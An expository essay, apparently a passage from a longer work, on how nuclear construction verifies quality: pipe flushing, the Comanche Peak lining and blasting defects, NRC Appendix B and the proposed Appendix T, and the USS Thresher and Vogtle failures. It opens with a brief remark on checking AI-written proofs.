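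By 2026 developers were giving models research problems, which have no answer key. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on the company's attempts at ten such problems, acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Lean proofs are now a practical alternative for some of this work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. If that ratio is at all typical, a developer should formalise a proof before relying on AI graders to check it.

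Most of the reasoning that people want from AI cannot be checked this way. A medical diagnosis or a legal argument cannot be written in Lean in any useful way, and it may take years to find out whether its conclusion was right. To check it sooner, human experts or AI graders have to examine the steps, and the AI graders may share the model's blind spots.

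## Flushing pipes in nuclear construction

A certificate lets someone confirm a program's answer without examining the program. The water from a flushed pipe is weaker evidence of a clean pipe, because it shows only the dirt it carried away. Nuclear builders still rely on flushing, partly because nobody can see into most of a finished piping system.

### Why the pipes have to be clean

Loose debris travels with the water until it reaches something narrow. It can hold a valve open, damage a pump, clog a strainer or lodge among the fuel rods and restrict their cooling. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, a failed pipe lining clogged equipment needed to shut the plant down safely. An NRC inspection report (1988) mentions this failure in criticising the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, which had used the same lining.

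Chemical residues cause damage more slowly. Stainless steel under tension can crack when certain chemicals are present, a process called stress corrosion cracking. In its guidance on pipe insulation, the NRC names chloride and fluoride as the main substances in insulation that promote this cracking. The NRC (2007) also tells its reviewers to consider lead, zinc, sulfur and mercury as contaminants that insulation may release. The NRC's *Piping, Pipe Supports, and Restraints* (2026), a procedure for its inspectors, covers protecting stored pipes from salt water and keeping fire retardants away from stainless steel.

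A final flush may come too late to prevent damage from these residues. Under NRC guidance on stainless steel, crews should remove contaminants completely before any heat treatment or pressure test. Residue left on a pipe during heating may attack the steel, and washing it off afterwards doesn't repair the metal.

### The rules on cleanness

In 1969 a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) began writing quality standards for nuclear plants. *N45.2.1*, its standard on cleaning, appeared in 1973. According to the abstract of *Cleaning of Fluid Systems and Associated Components During Construction Phase*, the standard stressed planning a cleaning programme so that systems would stay clean during and after installation. Flushing was meant to follow that effort.

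The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear plants until the NRC took over in 1975, endorsed the standard in March 1973 in Regulatory Guide 1.37. The guide gave builders one acceptable way to meet the legal requirements for quality assurance. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society that sponsored the standard, later moved the 1980 version into a new standard, NQA-2. The rules then became Subpart 2.1 of NQA-1, and the NRC endorsed the 1994 edition of NQA-1 when it revised the guide in 2007.

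The NRC withdrew the guide in July 2014, but its *Bases for withdrawal of Regulatory Guide 1.37* explains that a broader guide had already endorsed a newer edition of NQA-1 containing the rules. The official notice, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.37, Quality Assurance Requirements for Cleaning of Fluid Systems* (2014), leaves existing plants' commitments unchanged. A quality notice from the plant operator Constellation Energy still tells suppliers to clean safety-related parts to the levels and classes of the old ANSI/ASME standard.

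Those classes run from A, the strictest, to D, which requires only a nominal degree of cleanness. Comanche Peak's specification for its service water pipes, which carried water from a reservoir, referred to Level D. When the plant's owner had an old lining removed from these pipes in 1988, the original criterion allowed no paint to remain. Two weeks into the work, engineers relaxed it to allow slight shadows and streaks, and up to ten quarter-inch specks of coating per square foot.

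Visual limits depend on the light and the inspector's eyes, so some specifications define both. For compressed-air piping, a person with normal eyesight typically must see no contamination under at least 1,076 lux, roughly the lighting for detailed workshop tasks.

The limits for a flush apply to what the filter catches. Typical limits in US government construction, which are not specific to reactors, allow slight speckling on the filter or a stated volume of debris, such as 0.1 or 0.5 cubic centimetres. No particle may be larger than about 0.8 by 1.6 millimetres. The water must also show no oil, discolouration or rainbow-like film.

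### How a crew flushes a system

The ANSI/ASME standard is a basis for writing cleaning procedures and is not itself one, so each project has to write its own. Details vary, but the work usually goes roughly like this:

1. The crew finishes all repairs to the pipes, since cutting or welding afterwards would let in more dirt.
2. They take out or bypass parts that would obstruct the flow, trap dirt or suffer damage. These include instruments, valve internals and orifice plates, which are discs with a hole that restricts the flow. They clean these parts separately.
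3. They clean and pressure-test the temporary pipes and fittings that will carry the flushing water.
4. They install fine strainers to catch debris, and blank off branches to force the water along the intended route.
5. They pump water through fast enough to carry dirt with it. A typical minimum is 1.1 metres per second through every part of the system.
6. They examine the screen, clean it and continue until it meets the limits. If the system still fails after four hours, a typical specification calls for a separate recleaning, for example with water at 60 °C or hotter.
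7. They drain the system, dry it if necessary, refit the missing parts, seal the openings and record the results.

*MIL-STD-1622B(SH)*, a US Navy standard for cleaning compressed-air systems, specifies that a temporary pipe used to bypass a removed part during flushing should be at least as wide inside as the piping it bypasses. The standard allows a crew to flush a large system in sections, provided they keep dirty fluid from one section out of any section that has already passed.

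Dirt can also settle where a pipe widens. Water moving at 1.1 metres per second in a 10-inch pipe slows to about 0.12 metres per second in a 30-inch pipe, because the wider pipe has about nine times the area. The flush may then carry grit out of the narrower pipe and leave it in the wider one. The Navy standard therefore recommends cleaning large, slow-flowing volumes individually and bypassing them during the flush.

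Temporary equipment used for flushing is also a hazard. The NRC's *Piping Systems Relied on for Safety* (2005), an inspection procedure for a factory making nuclear fuel, lists poor control over installing and removing cleaning and flushing devices as a common fault in earlier construction. If a crew forgets to remove a blanking plate or a clogged strainer, it becomes a worse obstruction than the dirt that was flushed out. Inspectors therefore check that the written procedure covers installing and removing these devices.

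### When a flush can replace looking inside

The strongest reason to accept a flush in place of visual inspection is that nobody can see the surface. Cleaning rules generally call for visual inspection where it is possible and use other evidence, such as the flush water, where it is not. But a surface that will be hidden later may still be easy to inspect now. The shipbuilder HII, for example, calls for a visual inspection when a component is ready for shipment.

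The Navy sometimes lets an inspection replace a test instead. Some of its compressed-air systems need a second flush with the flow reversed. A shipyard may omit this flush if local engineers agree and the crew has cleaned all the pipes and large housings beforehand. The crew must also take out the removable internal parts before the first flush and look into every cavity after it. This inspection covers the places where dirt is most likely to collect.

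One of the six conditions for replacing an inspection with a later test is that late repair is easy, and a flush meets it unusually well. The crew often doesn't need to know which weld the grit came from, because the water has already carried it into the strainer. If dirt keeps coming, they do need to find the source, and testing in sections helps. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship systems command, requires a separate cleanliness check for each leg of a multi-leg flush.

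Repeating the test until it passes raises a different problem. If the water is steadily removing dirt, a clean screen after six dirty ones is good news. But suppose that a closed-off branch releases grit only now and then, so that one screen in ten comes out clean by chance while plenty of grit remains. A crew that examines up to ten screens and stops at the first clean one has a 65% chance of accepting the pipe. If the crew needs three clean screens in a row, the chance is below 1%. (This assumes that each screen's result is independent of the last, which is doubtful if the grit comes out in bursts.)

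### What the water leaves behind

For loose grit in the main flow, the flush is a good test. Several other kinds of contamination can be present without changing its result:

- In a dead leg, a branch closed at one end, the water hardly moves, so the dirt stays there.
- Scale and paint may cling to the wall during the flush and come off later.
- Chloride dissolves and passes straight through a screen. It takes a chemical analysis to find it, and residue in a crevice may not reach the water at all.
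- Fine or narrow particles can also get through. Typical screens have openings of 0.6 to 0.85 millimetres, so a sliver 0.8 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres long breaks the usual size limit but could slip through the coarsest screen end first.

Pumping faster helps remove loose grit and perhaps some of the scale. It removes little chloride from crevices or dirt from dead legs. For those, a crew has to open the branch, analyse a sample or prevent the contamination.

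The flush may also be gentler than service. If crews flush a system cold and then run it hot, the pipes expand and contract, which can loosen scale that the cold water left in place. An emergency pump may also draw water along a route that the flush never used. Crews can reduce these risks by flushing the emergency routes and examining the permanent strainers again after the first hot run.

Dirt in the temporary pipes can make a clean system fail the flush test, which wastes time but does not harm the plant. A torn screen is more serious because it can make a dirty system pass. The crew has to check the screen before and after the flush to know whether it can trust the result.

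After the flush, the crew refits the valve parts and instruments it had removed, so the flush does not test them in place. A pipe that nobody touches afterwards still needs caps that fit. The recurring faults listed by the NRC include mud and sand in pipes, and covers that were adequate when new but had worn or torn without anyone noticing. Water left standing in a pipe can also start corrosion.

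### The lining at Comanche Peak

The case the NRC criticised in 1988 began with a coating that nobody had checked properly. Comanche Peak's service water system cooled the emergency diesel generators and other safety equipment. Its carbon steel pipes had an epoxy lining, Plasite, to protect them from the slightly corrosive reservoir water. The pipe supplier applied the lining in a workshop under a quality programme, but after the pipes were welded together on site, a contractor coated the areas around the welds without any such controls.

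Defects in the lining were discovered in 1980. Gibbs & Hill, the plant's designer, evaluated them, and the owner, TU Electric, concluded that it did not have to report them to the NRC. Around the same time, engineers reclassified the coating and its application as unrelated to safety, reasoning that the plant would remain safe if it lost the lining.

The NRC found several gaps in that reasoning. The evaluation left out the possibility that the lining might come off in sheets and block the flow of coolant. It covered the effect on only one kind of heat exchanger, although the system also served other equipment. There was no evidence of an extensive inspection of the roughly 15,000 feet of pipe in the plant's two units, so nobody knew how far the defects extended.

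The evaluation also relied on future inspections to catch corrosion, without establishing that an adequate inspection programme existed or ever would. The contractor's work had not been checked at the time, so the evaluation was substituting later inspections for that check, but the NRC found no evidence of an effective inspection programme between 1980 and 1985.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reported a failure of the same lining at another plant in 1983, and the NRC issued a notice about it in 1985. TU Electric relied heavily on the 1980 evaluation when it reviewed these warnings. In September 1985 a paint foreman found more defects, but the company did not tell the NRC until January 1986, after corrosion had caused welds to fail.

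A later examination found small blisters spread evenly over the lining, all of which broke when scraped with a putty knife. The examiners blamed porosity, excessive thickness and poor preparation of the steel. The workshop's coating still adhered, but the coating applied on site was breaking down. The NRC's inspector crawled through about 900 feet of the larger pipes and found the worst corrosion mainly at the welds that the site contractor had coated. Some pits were elsewhere, so the lack of controls on site can't explain all the damage.

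A flush before start-up would probably have missed this, because the new lining might well have stayed on the wall, leaving the screen clean, and failed only after years of contact with water. By 1988 the Unit 1 system had run or stood full of water for about six years. Looking at the finished paint might have missed it too, since paint hides the preparation underneath. As with welding, an inspector would have had to check the work as it was done, by examining the bare steel before the contractor coated it and then measuring the coating's thickness.

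The NRC was less strict about small amounts of debris. TU Electric eventually had the lining removed from Unit 1, and calculated that the remaining coating would amount to about a cupful if it all came loose at once. The inspectors' observations inside the pipes agreed with this, and the NRC accepted that so little could be ignored. This was a much better argument than the one from 1980 because TU Electric knew how much material was left.

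### A clean pipe with a hole in it

The removal created a new defect. Contractors pulled a device through the 10-inch pipes with two spinning nozzles that blasted grit at the wall. Tests had suggested that even if the device stalled for two minutes, it would remove only 0.012 inches of steel. A company memo concluded that nobody needed to keep monitoring the wall's thickness.

Engineers then checked the blasted pipes on video, accepted them and returned them to service. When the pipes were filled with water, one leaked. The blaster had apparently stuck and cut a half-inch hole through a wall nominally 0.365 inches thick. It had also worn away the opposite side of the pipe.

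Here a later test found what a poor inspection had missed. The engineers had no written procedure for the inspection, and TU Electric found that it had mislabelled some of the tapes. In an internal memo, *TU Electric Response to EA 88-310*, the NRC inspector Phillips adds that the camera's angle distorted the view and that at least one pile of sand hid the surface beneath it.

But the water revealed only damage that went all the way through the pipe wall. TU Electric later found about 80 other blast marks, according to Phillips. Eight were more than 0.1 inches deep, and one was 0.307 inches. The wall had averaged 0.390 inches thick before the work, so perhaps 0.08 inches remained at that spot, compared with the manufacturer's minimum of about 0.32 inches. A pipe can hold water with far less steel than its specification requires, and corrosion would have continued to thin the wall.

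TU Electric argued that the damage affected a small part of one of the system's two trains (duplicate sets of equipment) and was not significant for safety. The NRC first considered a single, more serious violation but settled on four at a lower severity level. Phillips, who had also written the 1988 inspection report, thought this too lenient and accused the company in a memo of giving incomplete and inaccurate information. The memo was his own view, not an NRC finding. The measurements of the marks are stronger evidence, and the company did replace several lengths of pipe.

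The company's quality staff had made five checks during the removal, but Phillips found that they verified only that the coating was gone and did not compare the wall's thickness with the manufacturer's minimum. A perfect flush could have shown that no loose grit or paint remained in the pipe, but it would also have missed the 0.307-inch gouge, which a thickness gauge could detect.

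## What nuclear quality rules let a later test replace

The pipe work at Comanche Peak came under rules that apply to safety equipment at every American nuclear plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually called Appendix B, dates from 1970 and contains 18 criteria covering everything from design and purchasing to cleaning and repair. A plant's owner may hand quality assurance to contractors but remains responsible for it.

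Appendix B gives no general permission to skip an inspection because a test will follow. Where inspection is impractical, it requires the builder to watch the work more closely. Other nuclear rules rely more on later tests, but each still depends partly on earlier checks.

### The criteria for inspection and testing

Criterion X requires the builder to examine, measure or test the product of each work operation "where necessary to assure quality". The inspector must be someone other than the person who did the work.

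If inspecting the product is "impossible or disadvantageous", the builder has to control the work indirectly, by monitoring the methods, equipment and people. If neither inspection nor monitoring gives enough control by itself, the builder has to do both. For example, once a crew has poured concrete around steel bars, nobody can see whether it filled the gaps, so an inspector checks the mix and watches the crew work it into place.

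Criterion X does not define "disadvantageous". Opening a sealed pump to inspect it clearly qualifies, since that could let in dirt. It is less clear whether expense qualifies. But a builder who argues that an inspection costs too much must then pay for monitoring, so the clause saves little of the money that people usually hope to save by relying on a later test.

Criterion IX covers special processes, including welding, heat treatment and nondestructive testing, and requires qualified people to carry them out using qualified procedures. Nondestructive testing, which includes X-raying a weld or sending ultrasound through it to look for flaws, is on the list even though it is a form of inspection, because its result also depends on how someone carries it out. An ultrasonic operator who holds the probe at the wrong angle can miss a crack and record the weld as good.

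Criterion VII covers purchased items. Depending on the item, the buyer may evaluate the supplier, inspect at the factory, examine the goods on delivery or rely on the supplier's evidence of quality. Evidence that the item meets the purchase requirements must be at the plant before anyone installs or uses the item, so a test after installation cannot replace that evidence.

Criterion XI requires a test programme to show that equipment will perform satisfactorily in service. The programme can include tests before installation, before operation and during operation. Each test must follow a written procedure that includes acceptance limits, and must use adequate instruments under suitable environmental conditions. These requirements make a test more trustworthy, but they do not specify which inspections it can replace.

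The clearest rule on replacement is in Criterion III, which covers design. It lets a builder check a design feature with a test instead of other methods, but the test must then include a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. This makes it a legal requirement that the test cover the conditions of service. If a valve has to close against high pressure in hot steam, for example, closing it in a cold, empty pipe is not enough.

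Under Criterion XVI, the builder must also find the cause of any significant problem and prevent it from happening again. If a late test reveals a serious defect, the builder has to work out what went wrong as well as repair the part, perhaps years after the original work was done.

### Accepting a part after installation

Requirement 7 of the NQA-1 quality standard gives buyers four ways to accept a purchased item, which they can also combine. They can accept the supplier's signed statement that the item conforms, verify the item at the factory, inspect it on arrival, or test it once it is installed in the plant (a *post-installation test*). For a post-installation test, the buyer and supplier must agree on the test requirements and the acceptance documents.

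Under ANSI N45.2.13, an older American procurement standard, such a test was to be the main basis for acceptance when the item was hard to judge until it was installed and running, or when it needed testing together with other equipment. Even then, the test was supposed to follow one of the other methods.

Suppose a plant buys a large pump. The factory can run it on a test stand, but cannot reproduce the plant's pipework, power supply and controls. Testing the pump in the plant therefore gives better evidence than the factory could of whether it delivers enough water there and whether it vibrates too much.

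The same test shows little about the alloy of the casing, small flaws inside the casting, or how the seals will behave after years of heat and radiation. A pump with the wrong seals may run perfectly on its first day. The buyer has to check these properties through material records, factory inspections or tests on samples. If a pump fails in the plant, crews may also have to get it out through pipes and walls built around it since it was installed.

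### Accepting ordinary commercial parts

Many useful parts come from manufacturers without a nuclear quality programme. US rules allow a plant to buy such a part and accept it for a safety function through a procedure called commercial-grade dedication. An engineer identifies the part's *critical characteristics*, the properties that together give reasonable assurance that it will perform its safety function. After delivery, the buyer or a specialist firm verifies them by inspection, test or analysis.

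This comes close to letting tests of the product replace control of the process. For a relay (an electrically operated switch), the critical characteristics might include the voltage at which it closes, the current it can carry and its ability to work during an earthquake. The buyer can measure the first two on every relay. The buyer doesn't need to check the colour of the case or know how the factory trains its staff.

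The method depends on the engineer knowing how the part can fail. If a relay manufacturer switches to a cheaper plastic that becomes brittle after ten years, new relays will still close at the right voltage. An engineer who did not list the plastic as a critical characteristic will accept them. The rules therefore let the buyer supplement tests with a survey of the manufacturer's controls, inspections at the factory, or the part's performance record.

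Fuses are different because testing whether one blows at the right current destroys it. The buyer can blow 20 fuses from a batch and install the rest, but 20 passes prove little about the others. To conclude more, the buyer still needs evidence from the manufacturing process that the factory made the whole batch in the same way from the same materials.

A part's history can matter too, because a worn circuit breaker may pass a test today and fail much sooner than a new one. In 1988 the NRC warned plants that suppliers had been selling refurbished circuit breakers as new, and asked owners to trace their stocks to the original manufacturers.

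### The checks before a new plant loads fuel

Under the older licensing system, a company first obtained a permit to build a plant and later a licence to run it. Part 52 of the NRC's regulations offers a combined licence that covers both. The NRC issues this licence before the plant is built, so the licence lists the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) for confirming that the finished plant matches the approved design. The owner may not load fuel until the NRC has found that the acceptance criteria are met.

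The scheme sounds like a set of final tests, but much of its evidence comes from earlier work. The AP1000, a reactor designed by Westinghouse, has entries such as these:

| Commitment | How the owner verifies it | When the evidence arises |
|---|---|---|
| Welds that hold pressure meet the engineering code | Nondestructive examination of the welds | During construction |
| Components keep their integrity at design pressure | Pressure test with water | After assembly |
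| Equipment can withstand the design earthquake | Tests or analysis of the equipment type, then inspection of the installed equipment and its anchorage | Before and after installation |

The list requires both the pressure test and the weld examination, and neither can replace the other. A weld with a deep flaw may pass the pressure test but crack after years of heating and cooling.

For earthquakes, the scheme combines a laboratory test with an inspection, because nobody can shake a finished plant as hard as the design earthquake would. A laboratory can shake one specimen of a cabinet, but an inspector then has to confirm that the installed cabinet matches the specimen and has the right bolts. Without that inspection, the laboratory result may not apply to the installed cabinet.

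For many entries, the acceptance criterion is that a report exists and concludes that the requirement is met. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the work, but the agency's final decision depends heavily on the owner's records. Until the NRC decides, the owner must report anything it learns that undermines a completed entry. This helps with changes after a test, provided that someone notices them.

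The owner has to finish the ITAAC before loading fuel, so they cannot include any test that needs a working reactor. Those tests come later, under other licence conditions. The ITAAC also cover only selected design features, so Appendix B still applies to the rest of the safety-related work. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, NRC inspectors found cables that violated spacing requirements, a fault that can exist while all of a plant's equipment runs normally.

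### Reinspecting Comanche Peak

Sometimes an owner has to verify work years after it was done. By 1984 the NRC's reviewers and a licensing board had raised doubts about design and construction at Comanche Peak. The owner set up a response team with outside specialists to assess the quality of the finished plant.

To check construction, the team sorted the work into groups of similar items, such as pipe supports or cable trays, and inspected random samples from each. The basic sample was 60 items, so finding no defects of a given kind gave about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the group had one.

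Sampling like this is a sensible way to find out whether a construction programme broadly worked, but it cannot show that every item is safe. If a sample of 60 supports from a group of 10,000 contains no bad ones, the group could still contain nearly 500. If one crew did most of the bad work, a random sample might include only one or two of that crew's items.

Extending a sample after a bad result also weakens the evidence slightly. Suppose a team that finds one defect in 60 items examines another 35 and accepts the group if all of those are sound. Under this rule, a group with 5% defective items has about a 7% chance of acceptance, compared with 4.6% if the team accepted only a clean first sample. The team can allow for this, but it has to set the rules before sampling.

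The reinspection found many departures from the drawings and specifications. The reviewers judged most of them harmless, but the findings also led to wider corrective work. The samples showed where more work was needed but could not replace that work, so the owner then revalidated much of the design and checked the hardware more extensively. The NRC licensed the first reactor in 1990.

Inspectors also could not reinspect some of the work. Concrete covered steel bars, later construction blocked the view of other items, and some conditions, such as the temperature of the steel before welding, no longer existed. The team reviewed the original records instead. Those records were the best evidence left, but they came from the quality programme whose reliability was in doubt, which was the reason for the reinspection. The reinspection was therefore weakest where it relied on them.

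### Whether to test the weld or the welder

Jack Devanney, an engineer who managed the building of large tankers before turning to reactor design, argues that nuclear regulators certify programmes and paperwork when they should judge the product. He thinks shipyards do better because they "test the weld, not the welder".

His example is the AP1000's structural modules, which are large steel sections that a factory welds together and a crane lifts into place. Shipyards routinely build ships from similar steel blocks. The factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, that made many of the early modules delivered them badly late. Problems with quality documents contributed to the delay, but so did problems with the fabrication itself, so removing paperwork would have helped with only some of it.

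Devanney is right that a good quality programme on paper does not guarantee a good weld. Examining a finished weld gives more direct evidence of its quality than a training certificate does, and better instruments now let inspectors measure more. For example, a portable X-ray analyser can identify many alloys in a finished pipe, where inspectors once relied more on tracing the paperwork back to the mill. If a reliable test covers a property, records of the process add little.

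Some properties cannot be measured without ruining the part being tested. An X-ray may reveal holes in a weld, but it cannot show whether heat has made the steel beside the weld brittle. To measure that, a laboratory has to break a piece. Engineers therefore break sample welds and then make sure that welders in the plant follow the procedure used to make the samples. Some electric cables also have to survive an accident after decades of service. A laboratory can age a sample of cable with heat and radiation and then test it, but that sample is no longer fit for use.

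Testing a welder usually means testing a weld. The applicant welds a trial plate, and an examiner bends strips of it or X-rays it. The examiner infers the welder's skill from this sample, but the welder may take more care during the examination than on the job. Inspecting production welds reduces that risk, and qualifying welders beforehand reduces the number of bad welds that inspectors have to catch.

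The regulations also distinguish paperwork problems from dangerous ones. In eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, a *deviation* is a departure from the technical or quality assurance requirements for a part. It counts as a *defect* only if it could create a substantial safety hazard. A sound weld with a missing record may be a deviation without being a defect, but someone still has to evaluate it. Devanney's complaint is fair when applied to the time and money spent evaluating thousands of harmless deviations.

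Good shipbuilding, as he describes it, combines final tests with close inspection throughout construction, so that inspectors see the steel before other work or paint covers it. The choice he offers is mainly between inspecting the product early and auditing the organisation that makes it. His argument does not support skipping both and only testing whether the finished plant works.

In the early 1980s, Congress asked the NRC why quality had failed so badly at several plants. The NRC responded with *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (1984), known as NUREG-1055. It examined five troubled projects (Marble Hill, Midland, Zimmer, South Texas and Diablo Canyon) and compared them with projects that had gone better. It concluded mainly that management at the troubled projects had failed to set up a system that controlled the whole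 project. Lack of nuclear experience was a common factor, and the NRC itself had been slow to recognise the problems.

All five projects were subject to Appendix B, so the report supports Devanney's view that having a programme proves little. But tests of the product might not have been enough. At Diablo Canyon, engineers used the wrong diagram when calculating earthquake loads on some equipment, and a perfect weld on a support designed for the wrong load would still pass inspection.

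At Midland, a building settled too far because crews had not properly compacted the soil beneath it. In a sense the building tested the soil, and the test worked, but by then the building was standing on it. (These are case studies of a few projects, and investigators who already know which projects failed can easily find bad management there. The comparison with better projects reduces this danger but does not remove it.)

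### The proposed Appendix T

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is considering a shorter alternative to Appendix B. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule the agency published in July 2026, includes a new Appendix T that some applicants could choose to follow instead. Appendix T responds to complaints that Appendix B is inflexible, has not changed in substance since 1970 and is unfamiliar to many suppliers. It draws on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers.

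An applicant would have to meet three conditions. An earlier "first-of-a-kind" plant of the same design must already be built and have operated. Any differences between the two plants must not change the classification, design, manufacture, construction or operation of the covered equipment. The application must include working procedures for the new rules, with a way to detect and promptly correct any decline in the equipment's reliability.

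Appendix T has 11 criteria. Four concern management, covering the programme itself, training, quality improvement and documents. Five cover work processes, design, procurement, inspection and acceptance testing, and maintenance. The last two require managers and independent teams to assess how well the programme is working. Appendix T also has separate requirements for software, which Appendix B does not mention. For all of these requirements, the applicant would match the effort to the equipment's importance for safety.

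The criterion on inspection and testing is much shorter than its predecessors. It requires the applicant to inspect and test "specified items, services, and processes" against established criteria, and to calibrate the instruments. The NRC's accompanying explanation describes it as applying to procured items and services, which is narrower than the wording of the rule. Several of the older provisions that bear on replacing an inspection have no direct equivalent:

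| Appendix B | Proposed Appendix T |
|---|---|
| Monitor the process if inspection is impossible or disadvantageous | No equivalent |
| Use inspectors who did not do the work | Independent checkers for designs, but no such rule for inspections |
| Show any mandatory hold points in the documents | Hold points appear only as an example in the NRC's explanation |
| Control welding and other special processes | General requirements for procedures and training |
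| Test a prototype under the worst design conditions if a test replaces other design checks | Verify and validate the design, with no such condition |
| Have evidence of conformity on site before installation | Verify purchased items, with no such deadline |

Applicants would also have to choose NQA-1 or another appropriate industry standard, and a detailed standard could restore much of this. They would have to address any gap between that standard and the criteria in Appendix T, but this requirement would not restore a safeguard that both omit. The effect would depend a good deal on which standards the NRC accepted in practice.

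The larger change may be in who oversees the suppliers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects suppliers for a first plant partly because design details and quality procedures are often unfinished when it reviews the application. It reasons that for later plants the design is complete and the manufacturing methods have already passed scrutiny, so it may not need to oversee suppliers itself. Owners would still have to assess and audit the suppliers.

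This replaces an inspection of the current supplier's work with evidence from an earlier plant. That evidence is good for the design, which stays the same from plant to plant, but weaker for workmanship, because a factory can lose its best welders between orders. The conditions also do not require the later plant to use the same suppliers, although the NRC considers its inspections especially likely to be unnecessary where it has inspected a supplier before. In its explanation, the NRC also counts plants built abroad when deciding which plant is the first, so another country's regulator might have done the earlier oversight.

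The agency also has fewer experienced people to do such inspections. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC had lost very senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The rule, issued in October, lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, though the NRC says it will still review each application independently.

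Appendix T is not yet law. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, which had not appeared by early December 2026.

The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, support the proposal. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the committee found Appendix T adequate for later plants in place of Appendix B. NRC staff had told the committee that Appendix T supported all the attributes of quality in the older rules. However, the committee found the scope inconsistent, particularly for equipment that is important to safety but not formally safety-related. For example, the software rule covers only the conditions the plant's design assumes, so it could miss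 digital controls meant for more extreme events.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also suggested reconsidering the restriction to later plants, since suppliers might otherwise need one quality programme for the first plant and another for its successors. Removing the restriction would be convenient for suppliers, but the NRC's argument for inspecting them less would not apply to a first plant, which has no predecessor whose suppliers have been inspected.

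## Defects that final tests missed, and defects that only a final test would have found

Nuclear rules call for both early checks and final tests, and six well-documented failures show what can happen when engineers rely too heavily on one or the other. A submarine, an American reactor, several South Korean reactors and a nuclear waste plant all had faults that an ordinary test of the finished system could not reveal. On a space telescope and a space capsule, engineers relied on checks of the parts and skipped a test of the whole system that would have exposed the fault.

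### The pipe joints of USS Thresher

The American submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive off Cape Cod, with 129 men on board. Its pipes carried seawater at the pressure of the surrounding ocean, and thousands of their joints were silver-brazed. To braze a joint, a worker slides a pipe into a fitting and melts silver alloy into the narrow gap between them. The joint is as strong as a weld if the alloy fills the gap, but a partly filled joint may look the same from outside.

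The builders inspected the joints by eye and tested them under pressure. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017), they did not look inside the joints because ultrasonic testing was still at an early stage. A half-filled joint can hold during a pressure test and fail later, after vibration and repeated dives have weakened it. Another U.S. Naval Institute article reports that brazed joints had recently failed on submarines six times despite passing their pressure tests. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, was worried enough to have the brazed joints in the reactor plant replaced with welded ones.

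The Thresher had also passed a much more realistic test, by diving to its test depth more than 40 times. But 40 dives without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7% per dive. The Navy then put the submarine through severe shock trials, and a shipyard worked on it for nine months, so the dives were only evidence of its earlier condition.

By 1962 the shipyard had a workable ultrasonic test. The yard tested every joint it had taken apart for repairs or alterations, but only 145 of the joints it had left alone. Of those 145, 20 (about 14%) were below standard. The submarine had 3,326 brazed joints of two inches or more in its critical systems.

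If the 145 had been a random sample, between about 9% and 20% of the untested joints would have been substandard, which could mean several hundred. The sample was probably not random, because the Navy's instructions covered joints that workers could reach. Joints that were hard to reach may also have been harder to braze well, in which case the true share was higher. Finding 20 bad joints in 145 was a good reason to test the rest, but the shipyard did not do so before the submarine sailed. According to testimony in the U.S. Navy's court of inquiry records, only one ultrasonic team had worked on the old joints.

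Nobody has established that a pipe joint sank the Thresher. The court of inquiry found that major flooding had occurred, and cited the history of joint failures in support. It also listed an automatic reactor shutdown caused by an electrical fault, and a weak air system that could freeze when the crew needed it to surface, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. Bruce Rule, an acoustics analyst who studied recordings from the Navy's underwater listening stations, has argued that the electrical failure came first and that no major flooding occurred before the hull collapsed. In a summary for the U.S. Naval Institute, a volunteer team that obtained 1,700 pages of the court's testimony links the apparent cause to the increased operating depth. Whatever the cause, about one in seven of the untouched joints that the shipyard tested was bad, even though the submarine had passed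 its pressure tests.

The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a certification programme whose participants recount its origins in NavSource's *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*. SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep the sea out and those the crew needs to recover from flooding. For each part, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a recorded observation, measurement or test that somebody else can verify. If the record for a joint is missing, the Navy treats the joint as unproven, however many dives it has survived.

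The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. This can't be attributed entirely to the records, because the Navy also improved the air system and changed its procedures for restarting a reactor.

### Cables too close together at Vogtle

Nuclear plants have duplicate sets of safety equipment so that a single accident cannot disable both. The duplication gives much less protection if the cables run side by side, since one burning cable can damage the next. At Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, the specification required a one-inch gap between safety cables and ordinary ones inside the switchgear cabinets, but NRC inspectors found in 2021 that the builders had not followed it. WABE's *Nuclear Regulators Up Scrutiny Of Plant Vogtle, Citing Issues* reports that the NRC launched its review after Southern Nuclear, the plant's operator, disclosed about 600 places where the separation was wrong.

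A cable carries current just as well half an inch from its neighbour as one inch away, so pumps still start, valves close and instruments read correctly. Unit 3 was in the middle of its hot functional tests when the NRC began its special inspection that June, and a plant with badly spaced cables could pass all of those tests. The spacing matters only after something goes wrong in one of the cables and, as with fire barriers, nobody will start a fire in a finished plant to test it.

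The effect on safety can still be large. Suppose each of two duplicate systems fails once in 1,000 emergencies. If they fail independently, both will fail about once in a million. If one failure in 100 spreads from the first system to the second, both will fail about once in 90,000, although each system on its own performs as before.

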